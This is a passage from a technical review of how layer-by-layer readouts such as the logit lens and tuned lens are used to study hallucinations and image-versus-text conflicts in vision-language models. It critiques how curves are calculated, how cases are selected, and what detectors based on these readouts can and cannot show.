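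The tuned lens has not helped at image positions. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained its corrections on about 1.15 million visual tokens in four vision-language models they had built from existing parts. They then had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five top-ranked words at a position related to the image. Compared with the plain logit lens, the share of positions with such a word rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three. The largest drop, from 34.3% to 25.2%, was in the model where the plain logit lens had worked best.

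A likely reason is that training never requires the model to produce a word at an image position, so its final distribution there may not describe the image. A correction that makes the readout match that distribution can therefore remove meaningful words.

### Normalisation

Even without a trained correction, the shape of a curve depends on how researchers calculate it. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 normalises a hidden state before the output head as follows:

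$$\text{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(h^2)}}$$

The division gives all hidden states a similar length, and $g$ then multiplies each dimension by a trained weight. Leaving out the division changes only the scale of the logits, while leaving out $g$ can also change which word ranks first.

The scale alone can produce a misleading curve. Without the division, if a hidden state grew longer from layer to layer but kept the same direction, the curve would rise steadily for the leading word even though the balance of evidence had not changed. The effect may be larger at image positions, since Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens often have hidden states 10 to 100 times as long as those of text tokens.

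Mixing the two procedures would be worse. If a program normalised the last hidden state, as the model does, but not the earlier ones, that difference alone could make every curve jump at the last layer. The formulas in Wang and colleagues omit normalisation even at the last layer, where the model certainly applies it, so the omission may be a notational shortcut. Only their code can show how they calculated the curves.

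### Which spellings to count

If several spellings of a word count as the same answer, a late switch from "yes" to "Yes" doesn't look like a change of answer. But this requires a rule for combining the spellings' probabilities, and the rule can change which answer is ahead. Suppose three spellings of "blue" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, and "green" has one spelling with 0.30. "Green" leads by 0.30 to 0.20 if each word gets the probability of its most probable spelling, but "blue" leads by 0.50 to 0.30 if the probabilities are added. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use the most probable spelling.

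The less common spellings of "yes" and "no" evidently respond to the image in ways that the two main ones do not. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the final logits of Qwen3-VL-8B to predict how much noise they had added to a picture. With only the two main tokens for "yes" and "no", the squared error was 0.78, where 1.00 means no useful information. With all the spellings of both words, roughly 10 to 13 tokens, the error fell to 0.10.

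Intermediate readouts can also be ambiguous when words span several tokens. The first token of "sweater" may be "swe", which is also the start of "sweet", so tracking only first tokens would not distinguish the two words.

### Logits, probabilities or ranks

A word's probability depends on the scores of all the other words in the vocabulary as well as its own. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, measured this effect at image positions, with normalisation applied. For each of 500 images, they recorded the probability of the tenth-ranked word at every image position and divided the 90th percentile of those probabilities by the 10th. The typical ratio was 13.8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.8 in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so words of the same rank can have probabilities that differ about tenfold within one image. Equalising the scale of the logits lowered the ratios only to 11.0 and 4.2.

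Ranks avoid this problem because they stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the words, but they don't show how large a lead is. Suppose the probability of "black" falls gradually from 0.90 to 0.51 while "red" rises to 0.49. The ranks don't change until the next small update makes "red" the top word. Marking only the layers where the top word changes, as Lyu and colleagues do, can therefore make a gradual shift look sudden.

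Also, some words rank high in almost any picture, so a high rank is evidence for an object only if it is higher than usual for that word. Jeong and colleagues averaged one divided by a word's rank over all image positions, which gives high ranks the most weight. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, differences between words explained 66.4% of the variation in this score, and differences between images explained the rest. The same caution may apply to surges across layers. If "bird" typically surges around layer 30 even when the picture contains a bird, a surge of "bird" before a hallucination is not a sign of error.

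The difference between two candidate words' logits is probably the most informative single curve for comparing them, because it shows how far one is ahead and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. It still depends on normalisation and on how well the output head fits the intermediate states.

Even in a carefully calculated yes/no curve, some movements in the middle may have little to do with the object the question asks about. In experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues, a classifier could often tell from the curves of "yes" and "no" whether a photograph contained a person, although the question was about another object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy was 75% or 90%, depending on the type of classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier could not tell from the final logits of the same two words whether a person was present.

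### How the choice of cases can create a pattern

A study's choice of cases matters as much as how it draws the curves. In the experiment behind DeCo, Wang and colleagues considered only hallucinations with a correct word on the final shortlist, and checked whether a correct word led by a set margin at any layer. This design could produce many apparent overrides even if the late layers had no tendency to suppress correct words. That weakness does not show that their conclusion is wrong.

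Suppose chance alone puts a correct word ahead in 10% of cases at any given layer, independently of the other layers. The share of cases in which it leads at one or more of the nine layers from 20 to 28 would be

$$1 - 0.9^9 \approx 0.61$$

or 61%. With all 32 layers, it would be 97%. Real layers are far from independent, because each one adds only an update to the hidden state it receives. If the nine layers always agreed, the share would stay at 10%. The true effect of chance lies somewhere in between, and it also depends on the required margin and on how many correct words are on the shortlist. The 61% has nothing to do with DeCo's hit rate of 61.69%.

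The leads that Wang and colleagues found were mostly in layers 20 to 28. The selection would produce some clustering even if the leads arose by chance. In early layers, all the relevant words may have probabilities too low for any of them to lead by the required margin. In the last layers, the hallucinated word has to come out ahead.

Requiring a correct word on the final shortlist also excludes the cases that would best support the early-error view. If 40 of 100 hallucinations had no correct word on the shortlist, the study would cover only the other 60. If a correct word led at some layer in 36 of those 60 and in none of the excluded 40, the study would find a lead in 60% of its cases, compared with 36% of all hallucinations.

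The missing control is the same count on correct outputs. Researchers could cut captions off just before an object that is in the picture, keep the cases with an absent object on the final shortlist, and count how often the absent object led by the same margin between layers 20 and 28. If wrong words lost such leads before correct outputs about as often as correct words lost them before hallucinations, changes of leader would just be normal in close contests. If wrong words lost them much less often, the override view would gain real support. The two groups should also have similar final margins between the competing words, because close contests probably change leader more often.

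### Evidence that the readout tracks visual content

The best evidence for the readout comes from image positions, where the picture shows the correct answer. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the output head to these positions in LLaVA-1.5. In 170 MSCOCO images with a fairly large object, they measured the share of positions covering the object whose top word was the object's name. At each image's best layer, this share averaged 23.7%. The best layer was on average 25.7 of 33, a count that presumably includes the input to the first layer.

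Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the figure somewhat, but the count misses many sensible answers. Positions on a patterned sweater gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond", and "cross", while others gave Chinese or Korean words for "year" and "month". With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, random words would almost never match the object. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, the average was only 6.5%, again at a late layer (25.1 of 29).

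Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses information from these positions. They replaced the visual tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 tokens per object, with an average visual token. About 72% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 had mentioned then disappeared from its descriptions, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. They had selected images in which the model needed visual information about the object to name it, so the 72% does not apply to all objects. Still, the model relies on the same positions to describe an object as those where the readout gives the object's name.

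However, a word that appears in the readout does not always affect the output. In a picture of apples, the readout showed numbers at some background positions, as if the model had stored the count there. Replacing those visual tokens did not change the description or remove the numbers from the readout. The researchers suggest that such words may be by-products of the language model's processing.

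A word may also become readable only after the layers where the model uses the information. Neo and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the object's positions and their neighbours while LLaVA-1.5 answered 100 questions. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance by 18%, and blocking it in layers 21 to 31 lowered it by 11%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Some of the object information therefore probably reaches the last position before about layer 26, where the readout is clearest.

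### What the output head fails to translate

Krojer and colleagues show how much the logit lens can miss. Their method, LatentLens, compares the hidden state at an image position with the hidden states that the same language model produces for nearly three million short image descriptions. It returns the words whose hidden states are most similar. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers examined, LatentLens gave a word related to the image at 68% of positions, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

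The 68% figure is generous because the judge accepted loosely related words and words for things elsewhere in the picture, but it applied the same standard to both methods. LatentLens succeeded at only about 12% of positions when the part of the model that connects the image to the language model had barely been trained, so the descriptions alone do not explain the result.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, its average was between 55% and 62%. Jiang and colleagues had found that the logit lens gave mostly unrelated words in layers 5 to 18 of this model. That result now looks more like a limit of the output head than an absence of visual information. In one example, where a picture showed the written word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato" or "es". This may be because the output head is trained to predict the next token, and "couch" is often followed by "potato" or a plural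 ending.

*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readouts at image positions can detect errors other than invented objects. The readout method finds the highest probability that the words of an answer reach at any image position and layer. A low value suggests a hallucination. The paper's alternative, ContextualLens, compares the hidden states of the answer's words with those of the image patches, without using the output head. The table shows average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B, where higher is better and the score for random guessing depends on the share of wrong answers.

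| Type of question | Random | Logit lens | Final answer probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Text in images | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |

The logit lens was close to random for relations, attributes and comparisons, and only modestly better for actions and text. In a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, it never beat random guessing by more than 0.03 on these five types. The probability the model assigned to its own answer performed better in every row of the table.

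Phukan and colleagues explain the failure with a question about the colour of someone's hair. If the model wrongly answers "green" and the person is wearing a green jacket, the readout detects "green" in the picture and the method accepts the answer. The method can check whether a colour is present, but not what it belongs to. Actions and written text are also difficult because they often take several tokens, and the output head scores tokens one at a time.

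These results apply less to readouts at the last position, which most of the override evidence uses. The hidden state there already reflects the question, so "green" at that position is a candidate answer about the hair. But the results show that finding the correct word readable somewhere in the image is weak evidence that the model had the right answer, especially when the question is about how things in the picture relate to each other.

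### Models that take in images through separate layers

Llama-3.2-Vision takes in images through separate cross-attention layers, which let the text positions draw directly on the vision encoder's output. The language model's sequence therefore has no image positions to read the way Neo and colleagues did.

The timing of a change is also harder to interpret. A readout taken just before a cross-attention layer omits what that layer adds from the image, so if the predicted word changes suddenly after the layer, the cause may be new visual evidence rather than a language prior. LLaVA-1.5 can also draw on the image in its late layers, but through the same attention blocks that process the text. The cross-attention layers in Llama-3.2-Vision process only the image, so researchers could compare readouts from just before and after each one to see which word it favours.

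A tuned lens trained only on text does not remove this difficulty, because the cross-attention layers receive no image during training and the lens cannot learn to correct for what they usually add. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained their lens for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision this way. The model's yes/no curves still predicted whether a person was in the photograph about as well as the other two models' curves did, with 69% or 90% accuracy depending on the classifier. Readouts from this design therefore contain visual information, even if they are a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

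## Do late shifts distinguish wrong answers from right ones?

A late override is a useful sign of error only if it is rare in correct answers. The experiment behind DeCo included no correct answers, and Lyu and colleagues showed late changes in accurate words mostly through examples. More recent studies compare right and wrong answers directly, and the most detailed comparison uses questions paired with a false description of the picture.

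### Photographs with a false description

In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied modality conflicts, where the image supports one answer and the accompanying text supports another. Their dataset, Conflict-VQA, has 5,969 questions about the presence, colour, other attributes, number, position and activities of things in photographs. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions of the scene that differ in a single claim. For a question about a man's hair colour, for instance, one correctly describes it as grey and the other describes it as blonde. Two researchers checked every sample.

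The layer-by-layer analysis used only questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with the true description. This left 2,506 questions for LLaVA-1.6-7B, a 2024 model also known as LLaVA-NeXT, and 5,252 for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The filter was meant to exclude failures of perception, but a model could pass it by reading the answer, such as "gray", in the description and ignoring the photograph. Asking each question with the image alone would have been a better filter.

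The measure compares the visual answer with the text answer after each layer:

$$\text{MDR}^{(l)} = \log \frac{P^{(l)}(w_{\text{vis}})}{P^{(l)}(w_{\text{text}})}$$

Li, Cheng and colleagues call this log ratio the modal dominance ratio. It is positive when the readout gives the image's answer a higher probability than the text's, and negative when the text's answer is more probable. The two probabilities share a softmax denominator, so the ratio equals the difference between the two logits. If a description had falsely called the blue umbrella green, the ratio would be +1 at layer 28 and −1 at the final layer.

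They locate the transition layer in two steps. The first uses entropy, which is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words:

$$H^{(l)} = -\sum_w P^{(l)}(w) \log P^{(l)}(w)$$

The layer with the largest drop in entropy marks the point where the readout begins to settle, usually 25 to 40% of the way through the model. The transition is defined as the layer, from that point on, with the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence between its readout and the next layer's. The median transition came at about 75% of the model's depth.

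### The direction of the shift

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, abrupt transitions occurred at similar depths whether or not the model went on to make an error. Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at direction, subtracting the average log ratio before the transition from the average after it:

$$\Delta\text{MDR} = \overline{\text{MDR}}_{\text{after}} - \overline{\text{MDR}}_{\text{before}}$$

| Group | Shift toward the text | Shift toward the image, or steady |
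|---|---|---|
| False description, model follows the text | 85% | 15% |
| False description, model follows the image | 11% | 89% |
| True description, correct answer | 9% | 91% |

The average log ratio was positive at every layer when the model followed the image, but when it followed the false text, the average was positive through the middle layers and negative in the late ones. In one example, a yellow banana lies next to brown doughnuts, and the description says the banana is brown. "Yellow" ranked first in the readout by layers 19 to 21, but "brown" then replaced it, and "yellow" fell to around tenth.

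These results show that an abrupt late change does not always signal an error. They also led to CALRD, a decoding method that tries to restore an earlier answer only when the model seems to have overridden it.

The false answer in this study comes from the prompt, so the errors resemble those caused by Halawi and colleagues' misleading labels more than they resemble an invented object in a caption. Language priors may also affect the curves in an unexpected direction. Bananas are usually yellow, so stored knowledge could put "yellow" ahead in the middle layers, whatever the photograph shows. Under the instructions given to GPT-4o, the false answer to a question about an object's presence is always "yes", so a general late bias toward "yes" would look like a shift toward the text on those questions.

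### How much the final answer fixes in advance

In the two groups that received a false description, the curve by definition ends below zero when the model outputs the text answer and above zero when it outputs the visual answer. A curve that starts near zero and ends below it has moved toward the text at some point.

A random process shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the log ratio starts at zero and takes 32 random steps of the same typical size, each equally likely to favour either answer. Count every run that ends below zero as a failure. The shift and the endpoint are sums of the same steps, weighted differently, and their correlation $\rho$ is about 0.87. If the steps are normally distributed, the share of failures with a negative shift is

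$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 0.83$$

The share of successes with a positive shift is also 83%, and both figures stay almost the same wherever the transition falls. A process with no tendency to override anything would therefore come close to the reported 85% and 89%. Li, Cheng and colleagues do not specify whether their averages include the last layer, but with a transition at layer 24, excluding it lowers the 83% only to 82%, because the neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information.

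Real layers don't take random steps, and one reported result differs from what random steps would produce. Random runs that end below zero are also below zero on average at every earlier layer, but the failures in LLaVA-1.6-7B were above zero on average until late in the model. This early lead for the visual answer is better evidence for an override than the percentages are, although a control without the image is needed to show that the lead came from the photograph.

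A test that used only earlier layers would avoid the circularity. Researchers could stop the curve at layer 24, for example, and try to predict the final answer from the curve up to that point. They would also have to control for the lead at that layer. Suppose the visual answer leads by 1 in two cases, but the lead has risen from 0 in one and fallen from 3 in the other. If the second kind of case ends in an error more often, the direction of movement helps predict errors. It would not help in the random process, where the next step does not depend on how the curve reached its current value.

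Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, come closer to such a test, though they measure the size of the lead and not its direction. They define a truth margin as the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other word:

$$\Delta M_l = z_l(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_l(y)$$

On adversarial POPE questions, this margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.70 in PaliGemma-3B and 0.63 in Qwen2-VL-7B. At the last layer, the margin should separate them almost perfectly, because the answer is right when the margin is positive. These AUROCs are lower, so they presumably come from earlier layers, where the eventual answer is only moderately predictable.

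The margin did better than the model's confidence in its own answer, which had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55. But the comparison is uneven because only the margin uses the correct answer. If a model leans toward "yes" on every question, the margin will be higher on questions where "yes" is right, whatever the model has extracted from the image. The log ratio in Conflict-VQA has the same limitation. Both measures can help explain errors, but neither can detect them when the right answer is unknown.

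The average curves also show that correct answers can emerge late. In LLaVA-1.5, the truth margin barely moved through layer 16, began to grow around layer 21 and was largest at the last layer. PaliGemma's margin peaked earlier, at layer 14 of 18. When PaliGemma wrongly answered whether a dog was wearing a collar, the correct "yes" rose through the first ten layers but fell behind "no" by layer 14. Individual cases like this fit the override view, even though LLaVA-1.5's average curve shifts toward the correct answer in the late layers.

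### Reversals in close contests

A reversal may mainly show that two answers were close. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying how hard it was to extract an answer from the image and from the text. The images showed coloured shapes, and the harder ones had small or partly hidden targets among distracting shapes. An easy text stated a false colour directly, while a hard one might say that a square was the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

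They gave the model each source separately and measured the entropy of its answer, $H_t$ with the text alone and $H_v$ with the image alone. The relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

A value below zero means the model was more certain with the text than with the image. If the entropies are 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the image, the value is −1. In all six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the chance of following the text fell steadily as the value rose.

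The balance point is the relative uncertainty at which a model followed the image and the text equally often. It was near or above zero in the LLaVA models and below zero in the Qwen models, so the Qwen models tended to follow the image even when the text was somewhat easier.

Zhang and colleagues then counted how often the leading answer in the intermediate readouts switched between the two sources. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when the relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times when it was further away. When one source was clearly easier, the model settled on its answer in the early to middle layers. As a control, some texts gave a conflicting colour for a different shape, such as a triangle when the question was about a square. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this caused only 0.35 switches, so a second colour in the prompt was not enough to produce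 the usual number.

By this account, the number of switches mostly reflects how evenly matched the answers are. When they are closely matched, the model gives the image's answer about half the time, so a detector that flagged every case with a switch would probably raise many false alarms. A fair comparison of right and wrong answers would have to match them for difficulty, which Conflict-VQA does not do.

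The conflict is also detectable before the model resolves it. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* that a linear probe can detect a conflict from the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OV-7B, and that the attention patterns linked to detection and resolution diverge at different stages. A later shift could therefore be the model resolving the conflict in favour of either source.

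### Counting the words that take the lead

When a question has two known answers, researchers can track which one the readout shifts toward. In an ordinary caption, they usually don't know which word is correct, so some detectors measure only how much the readout changes.

*SAKED* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between consecutive layers, which is also used to locate the transition in Conflict-VQA. It associates stable readouts in layers 24 to 27 with more faithful words. Its example of instability is the word "people", for which the divergence rises sharply around layer 28. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, however, correct answers had similar spikes at similar depths, so these spikes are not specific to errors, though their size may still carry some information in captions.

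Shoby, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Causes Hallucination*, count how many different words rank first at some layer. Their Overthinking Score multiplies the share of distinct top words by the average entropy:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of distinct top words}}{L} \times \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H^{(l)}$$

$L$ is the number of layers. With 16 distinct top words over 32 layers and an average entropy of 5, the score is 2.5. In one of the paper's examples, the readout settles early on "cat", which is in the picture, and the score is 0.388. In another, the readout passes through "apple", "sink", "lemon" and "soap" before the model writes "dish", which is not in the picture, and the score is 2.701.

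"Overthinking" means something different here than it does in Halawi and colleagues' work, because the correct word need not have ranked first at an earlier layer. A late override barely changes the score. If "green" replaces "blue" near the end, the count rises from 16 to 17 and the score from 2.5 to about 2.7. A late correction raises the score by the same amount. Because the early layers often produce unrelated words, much of the score may also reflect how long the readout takes to become meaningful.

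Shoby and colleagues built their detectors by training classifiers on the score together with each layer's entropy and its attention to the image and the preceding text. The training and test data came from captions of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs, and GPT-4o labelled each object as real or hallucinated. The classifier that did best on most measures used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives its F1 score in percent beside those of three earlier detectors.

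| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer attention to the image (Jiang and colleagues) | 69.35 | 47.84 | 50.20 | 56.87 |
| HalLoc (image features and a separate trained model) | 73.68 | 67.11 | 74.75 | 49.44 |
| MetaToken (final-layer probabilities and attention) | 75.95 | 67.15 | 74.43 | 65.54 |
| Shoby and colleagues | 78.95 | 74.54 | 74.43 | 71.58 |

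The first three columns show results on MSCOCO. The detectors had not seen images from AMBER in training. The new detector did best on the two older models and on AMBER, but on Qwen3-VL its F1 only equalled MetaToken's.

The F1 scores make all the detectors look better than they are. HalLoc scored 49.44 on AMBER even though its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Only about 2% of the objects were hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would get about the same score if F1 were calculated separately for real and hallucinated objects and then averaged. If the scores are such averages, 71.58 corresponds to an F1 of only about 44 for the hallucinated objects.

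How much the Overthinking Score contributes depends on what else a detector uses. Adding it to Shoby and colleagues' other features raised AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 from 0.866 to 0.897, but adding it to the MetaToken detector in the table raised it only from 0.890 to 0.892. They conclude that every earlier detector improved substantially with the score. All five versions they tested gained in AUROC, but F1 fell in three of them.

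They also ran a test with subsets of layers, which is close to the earlier-layers test that Conflict-VQA lacks. For LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC was as follows:

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.851 |
| 5 to 18 | 0.874 |
| 19 to 31 | 0.889 |
| 31 only | 0.838 |
| All | 0.897 |

The first five layers alone did better than the last layer alone, and adding the remaining 27 layers improved the result by less than 0.05. Taken at face value, this supports the view that errors start early. Shoby and colleagues argue that early activations carry misleading associations forward.

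But readouts in the first five layers are mostly meaningless, so the classifier may well have used something else. One of its features is the average attention per preceding text token, which tends to shrink as a caption gets longer and so indicates the word's position. Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 in the study by Chen and colleagues. The comparison includes no detector that uses position alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.851 depends on position.

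The evidence for misleading associations also does little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. On MSCOCO, most hallucinated object names were close in meaning to a word that had led at an intermediate layer, such as "dish" after "sink". The share ranged from 64% in LLaVA-1.5 to 85% in Qwen3-VL. But correct object names were about as similar to the words that had led before them. The average similarity was 41.6% for correct names and 40.6% for hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5, and 55.1% and 58.6% in Qwen3-VL. Evidently, a related word often leads at an earlier layer before any object name.

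### How early the probability gathers

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, asked whether a model settles on its likely words earlier when it is right. They had InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT describe AMBER images. For each object word, they took the $K$ most probable words in the final distribution, called this set $S_K$, and measured the total probability of the set after every layer:

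$$M_K(l) = \sum_{w \in S_K} p_l(w)$$

In layers 20 to 30, this total was higher on average for words that described the image correctly than for hallucinated ones. The gap persisted for values of $K$ from 20 to 80. With $K = 40$, hallucinated words also had a lower average over all layers.

But the measure does not show which word in the set is ahead. In the blue umbrella example with $K = 2$, the set contains "green" and "blue". Their combined probability is 0.95 at layer 20, 0.99 at layer 28 and nearly 1 at the end, which does not show that "green" overtook "blue". A set of 40 words will often contain both a hallucinated object and a correct alternative, so one can override the other without changing the curve.

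The final layer also determines which 40 words are in the set, so part of the curve again depends on its endpoint. If the model is less certain when it hallucinates, those words will have less probability at the last layer and probably at earlier ones too. Comparing words with the same final confidence would show whether timing helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones beyond what confidence already shows.

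Fazli and colleagues show the difference in average curves and histograms but do not test whether it can be used to detect hallucinations. They compare their own decoding method with other methods for reducing hallucinations, such as OPERA and VCD. Their results are consistent with those of Shoby and colleagues. In both studies, predictions tend to be more uncertain across the layers for hallucinated words, but this could occur even if the model never favored a correct word and then switched away from it.

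### Late flips toward the image

The strongest reason not to treat late flips as errors is that they appeared in the model that followed the image more often. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, introduced CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled dataset of images paired with false statements. Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer supported by the image in 80.7% of conflicts, compared with 9.2% for LLaVA-v1.6. The logit lens showed a sharp flip in Qwen's late layers, while LLaVA committed to an answer in its middle layers.

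The abstract does not give the direction of Qwen's flip, but Qwen followed the image in 80.7% of conflicts, so at most 19.3% can have ended with a flip to the text. If a late flip occurred in more than about 39% of conflicts, most of those flips must have gone toward the image. The flip therefore usually produces the right answer if it is typical of Qwen2.5-VL on this dataset, but it would fit the override view if it occurs mainly in the minority of cases where Qwen follows the text.

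The layers around the commitment also matter in that minority. Replacing their feed-forward outputs changed the answer in 73.3% of the cases where Qwen had followed the text, but in only 23.4% of such cases for LLaVA. Processing in these layers therefore contributes to some of Qwen's errors, but this result doesn't establish the usual direction of the model's late flips.

Late flips toward the image also occur. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. In the middle to late layers, the models' predictions moved from the usual colour to the pictured one, often flipping between the two on the way. Here the image overrides an earlier language prior, the reverse of the order in the override view.

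LLaVA-v1.6's commitment in the middle of the network also seems to conflict with its late reversal on Conflict-VQA. The difference may partly depend on what counts as late, since the reversal in the banana example came after layer 21 of 32. The tasks also differ. On the full Conflict-VQA dataset, the same family's 7-billion-parameter model answered 42% of questions correctly despite the false descriptions, far above the 9.2% on CLEVR-CONFLICT. When a false statement dominates from the middle layers onward, the model can answer wrongly without any late change that a detector could find.

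The lack of a clear difference between wrong and right answers in the readouts also doesn't rule out harmful processing. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Llama-3.2-Vision was the only model without a clear difference, yet it responded most cleanly when the researchers suppressed the components they had linked to hallucination.

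## Is the visual evidence erased or outvoted, and which components decide?

Suppose a model calls a blue umbrella green. The visual evidence has been erased if nothing in the late hidden states still distinguishes a blue umbrella from a green one. It has been outvoted if it survives but other components raise the logit of "green" above that of "blue". The model could also fail without either happening, if the evidence stayed at the image positions and never reached the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

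Any repair depends on whether the visual evidence is erased or outvoted. Weakening the opposing components can let outvoted evidence determine the answer, but erased evidence has to come from an earlier layer. Probes can show whether the evidence is present, and interventions can show whether the model uses it, but intermediate readouts cannot distinguish erased evidence from outvoted evidence.

### What remains at the image positions

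Some findings suggest that the visual evidence is erased. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well the hidden states at image positions support visual tasks in models such as LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024). Performance on segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to an object, improved until layers 14 and 15 and then dropped steeply. DeCo's probes at the last position also gradually lost accuracy towards LLaVA's final layers.

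Losing visual information at the image positions does no harm, though, if the model has already moved what it needs to the text positions. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) blocked information from passing from image to text positions in a growing number of layers, starting from the input. Blocking the first six layers left average performance on six tasks above 90% of normal. Performance fell to chance only when the block covered about half the network. In a 32-layer model, *VisiPruner* (2025) discarded all visual tokens from layer 26 onwards, and accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs went from 61.95% to 61.91%.

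*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divides the information that predicts the answer by source. At the last of 32 layers, 6.4% was available only from the visual side and 82.4% only from the language side. The paper interprets this as visual evidence re-encoded in the language representation. The visual-only share would fall whether the evidence was successfully transferred or lost, so the figure does not by itself support erasure.

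In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 ordinary photographs, to study their wrong answers. They applied the output head to the visual tokens covering the object, recorded how the right answer ranked against its alternatives at every layer, and trained a simple classifier on these ranks. They used a similar probe to check whether the model had represented the object itself. Evidence of both the object and its correct attribute was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

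A probe can make mistakes, so they also derived a lower bound on $\mu$, the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after the evidence is obscured})}$$

Both probabilities refer to wrong answers. Obscuring the evidence means, for example, blurring or partly covering the object. The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when it is obscured. The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

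Most of these errors are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to encode the image. But the classifier combines all layers, so it would also count evidence that was present at layer 15 and gone by layer 28, and it doesn't show whether the evidence reached the last position. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. So in some cases the model had probably encoded the evidence but not retrieved enough of it.

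### A blue banana in ten models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran the broadest study of such failures, testing ten models released between 2023 and early 2025, which they list at 7 to 72 billion parameters. The images come from the dataset behind *Pixels Versus Priors*. They include 493 images of an object in an unusual colour, such as a blue banana, and another 727 examples that reverse the usual sizes of two objects.

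Readouts at the last position were used to find the crossover, the first layer at which the pictured colour took a stable lead over the usual one. On average, it came 36% to 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. As in *Pixels Versus Priors*, the image typically overtakes the language prior. A failure is a case where the usual colour is ahead at the end of the network.

To test whether failures start with weaker visual evidence, the researchers trained probes on the hidden states. At 10% of the network's depth, the probes for the seven smaller models already had an AUROC between 0.865 and 1.000. Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. The researchers also measured how far the hidden state moved when they replaced the ordinary picture with the recoloured one. In six of the ten models, this distance did not differ significantly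 between successes and failures, and in three others it was slightly larger in failures.

The exception was LLaVA-1.5-7B, the source of most of the override evidence. Its average distance was 32.0 in successes and 26.8 in failures, so weaker encoding may contribute to its errors.

These comparisons of successes and failures also come too early in the network to rule out erasure. The researchers measured the distances at 75% of the crossover depth, which is about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The evidence could be equally strong in successes and failures there and still disappear from the failures later. Probes at 97% depth are more informative. Their AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for successes and failures together, and it was 1.000 in InternVL2-8B. That model answered about 16% of such questions wrongly in a later experiment. At that error rate, a probe that was perfect on the successes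 but had to guess on the failures would reach only about 0.92, so the evidence must have survived in most of InternVL2's failures.

This is good evidence against erasure, but the probes might rely on something correlated with the attribute, such as traces of the recolouring, rather than the attribute itself. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether the models encode the attribute.

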